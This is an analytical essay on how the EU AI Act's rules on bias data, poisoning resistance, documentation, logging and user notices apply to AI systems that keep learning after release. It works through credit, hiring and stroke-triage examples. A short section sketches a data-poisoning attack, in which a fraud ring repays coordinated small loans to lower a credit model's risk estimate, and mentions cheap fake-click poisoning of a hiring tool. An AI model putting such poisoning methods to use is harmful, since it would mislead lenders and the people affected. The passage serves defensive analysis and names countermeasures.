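To find out whether a loop harms a particular group, a provider must know who belongs to that group. EU data protection law heavily restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The Act has an exception for bias detection, which the European Union moved from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a in 2026. It has applied since summer 2026, an early start meant to give providers time to prepare (Recital 9). The lender needs no exception to compare women with men or younger applicants with older ones,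 because sex and age are not special categories.

Under Article 4a(1), providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if they cannot do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must also secure the sensitive data, limit its reuse, document why they need it and prevent other parties from accessing it. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

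Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The permission covers biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 4a(2) does not require anyone to look for these biases.

The deletion rule is awkward for an adaptive system. If the lender corrects a bias against an ethnic minority in March and deletes the data, the loop may recreate the bias by September. The lender would then have to show again that it needs such data, and collect it again. It could argue that a bias is not corrected while the loop that produces it still operates, but the wording of the rule favours early deletion.

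The ban on sharing stops the twelve retailers from sending their sensitive records to the vendor, so the vendor cannot pool them to test the hiring tool for ethnic bias. Each retailer may test its own copy, but one with 30 minority applicants a year will learn very little from its own records.

Sensitive data can show that the lender refuses 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 45% from another, but not how many of those refusals were mistakes, because the lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

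### Deliberate poisoning

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data. If an online learner updates every night, attackers have a chance to poison its data before each update.

A fraud ring could poison a credit model by taking out 100 small loans under similar profiles and repaying them all. In a leaf with 20 defaults among 400 borrowers, this would lower the estimated risk from 5% to 4%. If the lender offers larger loans to lower-risk borrowers, the ring could then borrow far more and never repay. The twelve-month wait makes this attack slow and expensive. A hiring tool that learns from clicks is easier to attack, because fake clicks cost almost nothing and take effect the same night.

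The fraud ring's repayments are real, so an error check would not catch them. Defences have to detect coordination, for example many new borrowers with the same address or employer, and limit how far linked records can change one leaf. It is also hard to say what counts as poisoning. An applicant who pays off a credit card because she has heard that it improves her score also influences the model, but she has really reduced her debts, and Article 15(5) gives the lender no reason to treat her as an attacker.

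## Technical documentation and logs for a model that keeps changing

Suppose a fraud ring poisons the lender's model, and the lender finds out two years later, when the ring stops repaying its larger loans. To repair the damage, the lender needs records made at the time that let it work out which repayments lowered the ring's estimated risk and which version of the model approved each loan.

The Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems. The documentation describes the system and shows how it meets the Act's requirements. The logs are automatic records of events during operation, such as a score, an update or a failed test.

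| | Technical documentation | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) |
| Typical content | Design, data, test reports, changes | Time, input, output, errors |
| Who keeps it | The provider | The provider and the deployer, as far as each controls the logs |
| How long | Ten years from release | At least six months |

These duties start with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* confirms for logging.

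### Ten years and six months

Under Article 18, the ten years run from the day the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. A lender that puts its system into service on 2 December 2027 has to keep the documentation until December 2037, even if it retires the model in 2030. The period does not restart with each update, so the lender has to keep the description of an update made in November 2037 for only a few weeks. A substantial modification probably does restart it, because the modified system counts as new under Recital 128.

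Article 11(1) requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date, and Article 18 requires it to keep "the technical documentation" available, but neither specifies whether that means the latest version or every version. The lender would be wise to keep every version, because its nightly updates avoid reassessment only if the change plan was in the documentation at the initial assessment. A file that staff have edited since then does not prove what it contained in 2027.

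AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends version control and protection against unauthorised changes. In one of its examples, a start-up keeps its documentation in a wiki and deposits the backups' access details with a notary for ten years.

Article 19(1) requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose". For credit scoring, an appropriate period is more than a year, because the lender learns whether a borrower repaid only after twelve months. If it deleted its logs after six months, it could still re-estimate the risk from the stored application, but it could no longer check the score it had used to grant the loan.

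Some logs count as technical documentation. Point 2(g) of Annex IV includes "test logs", and AESIA's *Records guide* (2025) lists it as one of only two points in the annex that directly concern log-keeping. The results of tonight's release test must therefore be kept until 2037, while the Act would let the lender delete tomorrow's scores much sooner.

### Annex IV and a moving model

The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* has nine points, and several of them fit a finished model better than one that is still learning.

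Point 2(d) requires a description of the training data, including their origin, their main characteristics and how the provider selected them. Suppose the lender built its first tree from 300,000 old loans, 20% of them to heavily indebted borrowers, and trains it on another 800 results each night. After 375 nights, half of the training data will have arrived since the lender wrote its description. If 40% of the new borrowers are heavily indebted, their share of the whole data set will have risen to 30%. The lender can keep the description accurate by describing the stream itself (its source, the rule for selecting results and the definition of a default) and adding new statistics every month.

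Point 1(a) requires the documentation to give the version of the system, "reflecting its relation to previous versions". For a model updated nightly, each version needs a record of the version it was updated from as well as a date, because dates alone don't show that relation after a rollback. If the lender restores the 3 March model on 20 March, the 21 March model is an update of the 3 March model and contains nothing learned in between.

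Under points 2(g) and 4, the provider must describe its metrics and explain why they suit the system. A metric can stop being suitable while the model is in use. If the lender reported the share of correct predictions, a useless model that predicted everyone would repay would score 96.4% when 3.6% of borrowers default, and 94.8% when 5.2% do. The economy would lower the score even though the model had not changed. Ranking accuracy avoids this problem, but it can miss a rise in false alarms, as Adam and colleagues found in their hospital simulation.

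Point 2(g) also requires test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", including those for pre-determined changes. AESIA would have each test record contain the date, the versions of the data and the system, the results and a signature. For the lender, which runs tests every night, that means 365 signed reports a year. A program can attach an electronic signature, but then no responsible person has looked at the results. The lender could instead have its head of credit risk sign a monthly report that lists every night's results, and have the officer who approves an unusually large update sign for that one separately. The head of credit risk is more likely to read twelve reports a year than 365, but the Act does not clearly permit this arrangement.

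### Which changes are "relevant"?

Under point 6, the documentation must also cover "relevant changes made by the provider" during the system's life. The Act does not define "relevant". Nightly updates probably count as changes made by the provider, even though the model updates itself, because the lender wrote the update program, chose its data and runs it.

AESIA treats point 6 as equivalent to the description of pre-determined changes in point 2(f) and requires the same information for both, although point 2(f) covers changes the provider plans and point 6 covers changes it has made. AESIA also wants the record of each change to name the sections of the documentation that the provider adapted. Taken literally, this would mean 365 entries a year for a model updated daily, most of them stating that no section needed adapting. But the word "relevant" in point 6 would have no function if every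 update counted.

Article 11(1) suggests a better test, since it says the documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities what they need to assess it. A change is relevant if it makes a statement in the documentation wrong, or if an authority would need to know about it to judge compliance. On most nights the tree's counts shift slightly, and the documentation remains accurate. But when a leaf splits and the estimated risk of heavily indebted applicants jumps from 3.6% to 10%, the lender should describe the change, even though its plan allowed the split.

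Small changes also add up, so the lender should compare each new model with the last version it described, not with the previous night's.

Updates that need no description in the documentation still need a register entry giving the version number, the version it was built from, the date and the test results. The update program can add this entry automatically, and the documentation can refer to the register.

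Smaller firms can provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees, because they face similar administrative burdens, according to recital 6. The form may shorten the descriptions, but firms must still keep them up to date, and Article 12 has no simplified version for logs. A vendor with 40 employees whose hiring tool learns separately at twelve retailers can use the simplified form, but it must still describe twelve diverging models.

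### What the logs are for

Under Article 12(1), a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. European Commission's *Article 12* adds that the level of traceability must suit the intended purpose. Article 12(2) requires the system to be able to record events relevant for:

- identifying situations that may make the system a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or that may result in a substantial modification;
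- the provider's monitoring after release;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

Because of the reference to substantial modification, an adaptive system's log must cover updates as well as applications and scores, and it should show how close each update came to the limits of the change plan. If ranking accuracy at the end of three successive months is 77.8%, 77.1% and 76.5%, the lender can see that accuracy is approaching the 76% floor. A log that recorded only "passed" would not show this decline. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Record keeping* recommends logging breaches of performance limits, but near misses are just as important for this purpose.

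Article 12 requires that systems be able to record events, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate, but neither expressly requires anyone to leave the recording switched on. A retailer that turned off logging in its hiring tool to save disk space would have no logs to keep. But it would probably breach its duty to follow the instructions for use if those include collecting logs. Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs.

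If the tool runs on the retailers' own computers, the retailers control the logs and the vendor sees only what they send. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 21(2), an authority that makes a reasoned request can likewise obtain logs from the provider only if the provider controls them. A vendor that wants to notice a possible substantial modification in one of the twelve copies should therefore secure access to the logs by contract.

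The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification. Under Article 12(3), those logs must record the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They don't have to record the model's version. It is also unclear whether naming the database is enough. If the police add and remove faces every day, the name doesn't show whether a particular person's face was in the database at the time of a search.

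The missing detail should come from two draft standards, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. ISO says the second covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logged events. The information model could give providers a shared format for recording updates. For now, AESIA lists common log fields, including the model's version and settings, the input data and their source, the output and the time. However, its sample log for a system that assesses staff for promotion omits the version, so a firm that copied the sample could not tell which version of the model had assessed an employee.

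### Reconstructing one refusal

On 14 March 2029 the lender refuses an applicant, and on 10 November she complains. If the lender deleted its logs after six months, it can no longer show even what score she received. If it kept them, it needs several things to run her application again:

| What the lender needs | What may have changed by November |
|---|---|
| Her data as the system received them | She has paid off a loan, and the credit bureau has updated her file |
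| The values used to prepare the data | The average income against which the system compares hers has moved |
| The model | It has had about 240 updates |
| The settings | The lender has lowered its risk limit from 5% to 4% |
| The software | A new version treats missing values differently |
| The result and any human decision | A credit officer may have overruled the score |

The complaint determines how much of this the lender needs. The lender can use the log to establish that the system estimated the applicant's risk at 10% when the limit was 5%. To find out whether she would have got the loan with a slightly lower debt burden, the lender must run the old model on altered data. If the leaf she fell into had split the night before, only the training records can show what caused the split.

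A version number in the log is useful only while the lender still has that version of the model. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists missing logs and lost artefacts among the causes of update opacity, where users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. Better explanations cannot help in these cases because the information they need no longer exists.

### Snapshots and replay

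The simplest way to keep old versions is to store snapshots. If the lender's model takes up 5 MB, nightly snapshots take up about 1.8 GB a year (5 MB × 365), which fits on a memory stick. Because the model changes only at night, each snapshot is the version that scores all 2,000 applicants the following day.

A system that updates its live model 1,000 times a day is harder to preserve, because two applicants a minute apart may be assessed by different versions. Saving a snapshot after every update takes about 1.8 TB a year. A firm can still afford that, but the amount grows with the size of the model. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. If it changed every night, the snapshots would fill about 51 TB a year.

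Replay avoids most of this storage. The provider keeps the starting model and everything that changed it, and repeats the updates up to the version it wants:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, bₜ, rₜ).

Here Sₜ is the model after update t, U is the update program, bₜ is the new data and rₜ stands for any random numbers the program used. A provider can record the random numbers by storing the seed, the number from which a computer generates them. If each record takes 200 bytes, 1,000 records a day add up to 73 MB a year.

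| Method | Storage a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly snapshots | 1.8 GB | Misses versions that existed only during the day |
| A snapshot after each of 1,000 daily updates | 1.8 TB | Storage |
| The starting model and all records in order | 78 MB | One lost record can spoil every later version |
| Monthly snapshots and all records in order | 133 MB | One lost record can spoil the versions up to the next snapshot |

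The records have to be in the right order. Suppose a model estimates risk with a running average in which each new result counts for 10%. The estimate starts at 10%, and the next five results are one default and four repayments. If the default comes first, the estimate ends at 12.5%, and if it comes last, at 15.9%. In a Hoeffding tree, the order determines which records arrive before a split and which go to the new leaves afterwards.

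Replay fails if the record omits anything that influenced the model. For the lender, those influences include human decisions, such as releasing a batch that the program had held back or restoring an old snapshot. They also include the choice of which fifth of the results to keep out of training. If the program makes that choice at random and nobody stored the seed, a replay will train on different borrowers.

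Even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce the model by replay. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, in standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When several processors share the work, that order can vary from run to run. The difference is usually harmless, but if two attributes are almost tied, it can change which one the tree splits on, and the replayed tree will then differ from the original. New software or hardware can have the same effect. Replay also fails if part of the system runs on a language model that another company has withdrawn.

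A provider can detect such failures by storing a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its exact state, after each update. If the replayed model has a different fingerprint, the replay went wrong. Buscemi and colleagues also list tamper-evident logs among the controls for human oversight. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to store a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that if someone later changes an old entry, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint.

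The Act does not require snapshots or replay. Article 12 covers the logging of events, Annex IV does not list the model's parameters as part of the documentation, and a provider may be able to use a signed test report to show that an old version complied. The Commission could add a requirement, because Article 11(3) lets it amend Annex IV in light of technical progress.

The lender has nevertheless committed itself to keeping snapshots, because its change plan requires it to be able to roll back to an earlier version and to compare every update with all earlier released versions. If the lender deleted the snapshots, it could not follow the plan on which its exemption from reassessment depends.

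### When a borrower asks for erasure

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a provider to keep only the personal data it needs for its purposes, and only for as long as it needs them. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases. Article 2(7) of the AI Act confirms that data protection law still applies.

The AI Act and the GDPR defer to each other on how long firms must keep logs. Article 19(1) of the AI Act requires at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, while Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR suspends the right to erasure where EU law obliges a firm to process the data. Keeping the logs for six months is the most sensible solution, because the AI Act sets a specific period and the GDPR does not set a shorter one. AESIA addresses the conflict only briefly, advising firms to take the GDPR into account when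 they set retention periods, to authorise and document every deletion, and not to destroy records involved in legal proceedings.

After six months the lender needs its own justification for keeping the data. It can justify keeping them for a little over a year to check scores against repayments. Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR also allows a firm to keep data that it needs for legal claims, which would cover the data on the applicant who complained in November. She may want the data kept more than the lender does, since without them she would struggle to show that the refusal was wrong.

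Keeping the full stream of training records is harder to justify. Because the AI Act does not require replay, the lender can hardly claim that the law requires it to keep every record. But if it erases one borrower's data, a replay may no longer match the original run. The tree checks a leaf after every 200 records, so removing one record can delay a split until the next check and change everything that follows. Corrections cause a similar problem. If the lender recorded a default by mistake and later fixes it, a faithful replay still needs the wrong value because the model learned from it.

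Removing the names does not make the records anonymous. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow about 1.05 million combinations. If all were equally common, roughly 70% of a year's 365,000 borrowers would have a unique combination. Real attributes are correlated, so the share would be lower, but many borrowers would still be identifiable to someone who knew them well.

Snapshots can contain personal data too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case. For the lender's tree, the answer depends partly on how often the lender takes a snapshot. If it stores one after every record, the difference between two consecutive snapshots reveals one borrower's attributes and whether that person repaid. A nightly snapshot combines the records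 of 800 borrowers, which hides most of them, but a leaf that only one borrower reached that night would still expose that person.

For the lender, nightly snapshots are therefore also better than replay on privacy grounds. The lender can rerun any past decision from the snapshot and the logged application, and can delete its training copies of the repayment records once they have served their purpose. A firm that needs replay can limit the conflict by taking a monthly snapshot and deleting the earlier records, since replay from the new snapshot does not need them.

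Deletion makes cases like the fraud ring harder to investigate. Two years later, the lender can tell from the snapshots on which nights the ring's estimated risk fell, but not whose repayments lowered it. It would have to work that out from its loan accounts, if it still has them.

### Keeping the documentation current

There is little direct evidence on how well firms keep their documentation up to date, because most studies check only whether they wrote any. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those they filled in least. These cards are voluntary, so providers with a legal duty may do better. But the study suggests that developers are least inclined to write even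 a first version of the sections on limitations and test results, which go out of date quickly in an adaptive system.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) adapts such cards to the draft AI Act. It proposes four cards, covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation, and tries them on three applications. Developers complete the cards as they work, which is easier than reconstructing their decisions for an auditor afterwards. The sequence suits a system whose development ends before its operation begins. In the lender's system, data collection and training continue during operation, so the data and model cards would never be finished.

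Joshua Hatherley has proposed "dynamic model reporting", which treats documentation of changing systems as a continuing task. Ferrario and Hatherley combine this idea with machine learning operations (MLOps), the engineering practice of tracking and comparing models in use. In their view, the Act helps identify which kinds of change matter, and MLOps provides the tools for tracking them. They illustrate the approach with a medical example but do not test whether it keeps documentation more accurate.

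The lender can easily automate part of this work. Its update program already has the identity of the new version's parent, the dates of its data and its test results, and can enter them in the register. The lender can also attach checks to statements in the documentation. If an author has written that a fifth of borrowers are heavily indebted, a monthly check can alert that author when the share leaves the range of 15% to 25%. A person still has to decide whether ranking accuracy remains the right metric.

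Updating the documentation automatically becomes risky when the program can change commitments as well as measurements. Suppose the lender commits in its documentation to a ranking accuracy of at least 76%, and a program replaces every figure with the latest result. If accuracy falls to 72%, the program will overwrite the 76% minimum with 72%, and the documentation will be up to date but no longer show the breach. The lender should let the program update measurements, but require a named person to approve any change to a commitment.

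## What users and downstream builders must be told about an update

Officials can demand the lender's technical documentation, but the people who work with a high-risk system rarely see it. Instead, they have the instructions for use that the provider writes for deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Articles 13, 15 and 25, which cover instructions, accuracy and suppliers, apply from the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

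The lender is both provider and deployer, so it writes its instructions for its own credit officers. The duty matters more to the twelve retailers, whose recruiters know little about the hiring tool beyond what the vendor tells them.

### Changes announced in advance

Three points in Article 13(3) deal with change. Point (b)(ii) covers the accuracy deployers can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Point (c) covers the changes to the system and its performance that the provider pre-determined at the initial conformity assessment. Point (e) covers maintenance, including its frequency and any software updates.

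A recruiter should know that the tool learns every night from recruiters' choices and that the same application may rank differently next week. It would also help to know how far a group's shortlisting rate can move before the vendor steps in. The retailers don't need the vendor's whole change plan, and a recruiter has no use for the learning program's statistical settings.

Article 13(1) supports this selection because it ties the degree of transparency to the obligations that providers and deployers must meet. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) found the same approach in the draft Act, which treated transparency as a means to aims such as accountability. They argued that research on explainable AI tends to treat transparency as an end in itself.

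However, the retailer receives all three items before first use. They describe what may change, but none expressly requires the vendor to announce a change when it happens. If in March the tool starts ranking applicants with career breaks lower, and the shift stays within the plan, the vendor could argue that its instructions had already covered it.

The retailer can point to two provisions. One requires instructions to be correct, so the vendor should revise any statement that an update has made wrong. The other, Article 14(4) in Osborne Clarke's text, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations and detect unexpected performance. A recruiter who knows only how the tool worked before March can hardly do that. The vendor might reply that both provisions concern the system as first supplied, but that argument is weak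 because the vendor keeps changing the system.

### An accuracy figure for a model that changes every night

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions. Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy and "consistent" performance throughout the lifecycle. The lender's model had a ranking accuracy of 78% at its conformity assessment, which the provider can declare in three ways.

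| Form | Declaration | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 78% | Out of date after a few updates |
| Range | 76% to 80% | An improvement to 84% falls outside it |
| Floor | At least 76% | A fall from 84% to 77% stays hidden |

Article 15(1)'s requirement of "consistent" performance is more sensibly read as requiring a system to stay above a minimum level than to stay constant, since a model that improved from 78% to 84% would otherwise break the rule. The Act's definition of performance, a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, also supports this reading. But knowing only that a model meets the minimum is not enough for a credit officer, who may have learned to trust it at 84% and would want to know that it now scores 77%.

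Article 13(3)(b)(ii) suggests declaring two figures, since it refers both to the accuracy for which the provider has tested the system and to the accuracy "which can be expected". The lender could therefore declare a measured accuracy of 78% on 2 December 2027 and an expected accuracy of at least 76% for as long as the system is in use, then publish a newly dated measurement every month. This also works for the hiring tool. Its twelve copies soon differ in accuracy, so no single measured figure is right for all of them, but the vendor can guarantee the same minimum accuracy for every copy and give each retailer its own measurement.

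The lender also has to specify what the floor applies to. Its test has a margin of error of about two points, so a model with a true accuracy of 77% would score below 76% on roughly one test in six. The lender can promise to withdraw any version that measures below 76%, but it can't promise that true accuracy will never fall below that level. The test's most recent loans are also a year old, so the figure describes how well today's model would have ranked last year's borrowers. This is a foreseeable limitation and belongs in the instructions. The European Commission has promised guidelines on high-risk requirements, which could usefully settle how providers of adaptive systems should declare accuracy.

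### Update opacity

An accuracy figure is an average, so it cannot explain why one applicant's score has changed. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley named this problem "update opacity" in 2025. By his definition, which Ferrario and Hatherley quote, update opacity means that experts cannot say why, in general, the current version of a model gives output y for input x when a previous version gave a different output z.

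Ordinary opacity concerns a single version of a model, such as a neural network whose calculations no one can follow. Opaque models and opaque updates can occur separately. The lender's tree is easy to read, and an officer can trace why it gives an applicant a 10% risk today and gave 3.6% yesterday. But if she can't find out why the leaf split overnight, the update is opaque to her. If a bank uses a neural network that no one can follow, and an update multiplies every estimated risk by 1.2, everyone can explain the change even though no one can explain the individual scores.

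Update opacity can have causes outside the model. A new cut-off, a different way of preparing data or a redesigned screen can change the output or how users should interpret it. Even when the provider has kept full records of such a change, an emergency doctor may not have time to read them or may find them too technical to use.

Ferrario and Hatherley interpret "say why" generously. They hold that a user needs enough understanding to identify what lies behind the change, communicate it and act on it, but not a full account of the mechanism. This makes the problem easier to solve but also changes it somewhat. A doctor who learns that a system now recommends more transfers for elderly patients can adjust to the change without knowing its cause.

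### A rule for when to tell users

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a three-step alternative to announcing every update or announcing none. Frequent notices would make the important ones easy to miss, but without any notices, users would keep relying on habits they formed with an older version.

1. The provider separates tolerable changes, which stay inside the assessed envelope (the range of behaviour and change that the conformity assessment covered), from those that fall outside it. Changes outside the envelope lead to reassessment, rollback or some other form of escalation.
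2. The provider defines a "trustworthiness profile", P = {(d₁, m₁), …, (dₙ, mₙ)}. Each d is a dimension such as accuracy, robustness or human oversight, and each m is the way to measure it. At time t the measurements form a list of numbers, m(t). A function L sorts every possible list into one of K levels, so the system's level at time t is T(t) = L(m(t)).
3. For updates that leave the level unchanged, the provider calculates the distance Δ between the measurements at first deployment and the current ones. If Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, it tells the users. The threshold ε is small enough to be crossed before the level changes.

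In the toy example, accuracy is the only dimension, and the levels change at 0.68 and 0.9. A system whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91 stays on the top level. A further fall to 0.89 moves it down a level, which signals that it no longer meets its predefined requirements. With ε at 0.03, the provider would already have told users about the fall to 0.91.

They prefer steps to a smooth curve because a curve would respond to every small fluctuation near the transition points. But small fluctuations can also move a system between steps. If true accuracy is exactly 0.9, measurement error alone will put the system on the top level about half the time and on the middle level otherwise. A provider can prevent this with a buffer, such as lowering the level only below 0.88 and restoring it only above 0.92. With several dimensions, L should also lower the level as soon as any one requirement fails,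 because good accuracy does not make up for bias under the Act.

The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the measurements. Suppose the lender tracks ranking accuracy, the refusal rate for applicants under 35 and the refusal rate for older applicants. The values are 0.78, 0.50 and 0.50 at deployment, and 0.79, 0.54 and 0.46 a year later. The distance is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, which exceeds the threshold ε of 0.05, so the officers receive a notice. If the two groups were equally large, the overall refusal rate would still be 0.50. Had the lender tracked only that rate and accuracy, the distance would be 0.01 and the officers would receive no notice.

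### A stroke unit after an update

The paper's medical example is a system for emergency stroke patients. It combines brain scans with data such as age and the time symptoms began, and recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. Doctors have minutes to decide, so they depend on what they have learned about the system by using it.

After eight months, new firmware in the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall accuracy improves a little, and the system stays at its top level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and borderline cases change category more often.

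Ferrario and Hatherley would put a short banner on the triage screen: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One click would open a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Managers and auditors would get fuller records. The hospital would also acknowledge the notice, so that an investigator could later check who had received it.

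They then imagine that four days after the update, a junior doctor who has not heard about it keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system stayed within the limits that were assessed, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can prove that the doctor knew about the change.

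The example makes a persuasive case for a notice, but a weaker one for the rule meant to trigger it. The two measurements it mentions, overall accuracy and calibration, barely move or stay within tolerance. The distance exceeds ε only if the provider was already tracking transfer rates for patients over 75 before it knew that an update would affect them. A provider could rely less on foresight by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and searching for the groups whose recommendations changed most. Some of the differences it finds will be due to chance, so it would have to confirm them on fresh cases.

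An acknowledgement also proves less than the paper suggests. It shows that a notice arrived, but a tired doctor may click it away without understanding it, and the click could then serve mainly to shift the blame to her.

### Who sets the threshold, and how many notices follow

The provider would define the profile and the threshold ε, and record its reasons in the documentation. The paper offers no general method for choosing them, because the right choice depends on the use. Providers often know little about daily work on a ward, and may prefer a high threshold because each notice invites questions from customers. The hospital knows which changes would disrupt its work, but cannot measure them before the update arrives. A sensible contract would therefore let the hospital choose the patient groups and the size of change it wants to be told about, and leave the measuring to the provider.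 The Act does not require such a threshold, though a provider could use one to decide when its instructions need correcting.

The rule measures change from a fixed starting point, which causes two problems for systems that change often. Once the lender's model has moved more than 0.05 from its state at deployment, every later version that stays beyond that distance triggers a notice, possibly every morning. And if the lender restores the original version after a year, the distance drops to zero and the officers get no notice, even though the system they use has just changed again. Measuring the distance from the last version users were told about solves both problems.

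Even so, a hospital ward that uses ten adaptive systems, each sending one notice a month, would receive 120 notices a year. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Those alerts concern individual prescriptions and are far more frequent than update notices would be, so the figures don't apply directly. But they suggest that providers should test whether users remember the notices, a question Ferrario and Hatherley leave to future research.

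### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Providers can also reduce the need for notices by making updates less disruptive. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can improve an AI system and still harm the joint performance of the system and its user. In their online experiment, participants learned where the system tended to fail and could either accept its recommendation or work out the answer themselves. If an update made the system more accurate overall but caused mistakes in new places, what they had learned misled them.

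Suppose a stroke system is right about 80 patients in 100. Doctors have noticed that all 20 errors involve patients who had an earlier stroke, so they decide those cases themselves and get them right. Together, the doctors and the system are right about all 100 patients. An update then corrects 15 of the 20 errors but introduces 10 new ones among the other patients. The system now scores 85, but the doctors still trust it on the other patients and accept the 10 new errors, so the team's score falls from 100 to 90. An update that corrected 5 old errors and added none would also score 85 but leave the team at 100.

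Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, for the disruptive update and 100% for the other. On data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They therefore added a penalty for new errors to the training objective:

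total loss = L(new model) + λ · L(new model, on cases the old model got right).

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the new model keeps more of the old one's correct answers but usually loses some accuracy.

Later research has mostly measured models alone rather than people working with them. In 2020, Megha Srivastava and colleagues found that compatibility problems arise even when the data stay the same, because training involves chance, and that training on large, noisy data sets often lowered compatibility while raising accuracy. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues studied updates to the language models on which specialised tools are built. Some correct answers became wrong after an update, even when developers repeated the specialised training exactly. A compatibility method reduced these reversals by up to 40%.

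Compatibility training is less suited to drift. If interest rates rise, some applicants whom the old model correctly rated as safe would now default, and a penalty calculated on old results pulls the new model towards outdated answers. The lender would have to calculate the penalty on recent loans. Notices are still useful even when an update is perfectly compatible, because doctors who don't know the system has improved will keep overruling it where it used to fail.

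The lender's change plan already includes a cruder safeguard, which allows at most 2% of decisions to change in one night. This limit counts corrected mistakes and new ones alike, and it compares each version only with the previous night's. Requiring a minimum compatibility with the last version officers were told about would better protect what they have learned from using the system.

### What suppliers must tell the providers they supply

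Many providers build on other companies' components, and an update can start with one of those components. The European Commission's *Article 25* page has the amended text of two duties to share information.

Article 25(2) applies when someone else takes over as provider, for example a retailer that substantially modifies the hiring tool. Since the 2026 amendment, the original vendor's duty to cooperate has expressly included, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception seems of little use to the hiring vendor, whose system was high-risk from the start. The wording also doesn't require the vendor to keep telling the retailer about later versions of its own system, although a failure the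 vendor discovers in them may affect the retailer's version too.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and those who supply systems, tools, services, components or processes for it to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment extended this duty to suppliers of AI models. Article 25(4) has no waiver like the one in Article 25(2), and CERRE considers it unclear whether a company that has ruled out high-risk use of its system still owes this cooperation if the system becomes a component of a high-risk one.

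Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, distinguishes between information that a supplier "pushes" to customers unasked and information that a customer "pulls" by asking for it. Push suits updates, because customers cannot ask about a change they don't know of. Pull is better for questions that only the customer can formulate, such as how a component handles applications written in Slovene. Schnurr suggests that suppliers might share how performance varies over time and between uses, what can make it deteriorate, and any newly discovered risks in components that continue to learn.

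Sending update notices directly requires a list of recipients, which is difficult to compile in a long supply chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies in such a chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. An integrator may never have dealt with the foundation model provider. If the integrator's tool retrieves information from a website while it runs, the website's owner may not know that the tool exists.

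Schnurr therefore recommends limiting Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each would collect the information it needs from its own suppliers and pass it on. This is practical and avoids burdening companies far from any high-risk use. But he concedes that Article 25(4) barely addresses those earlier supply relationships, which would depend on ordinary contracts. If the fine-tuner has no contractual right to be told about changes, it has nothing to pass on.

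### Updates to general-purpose models

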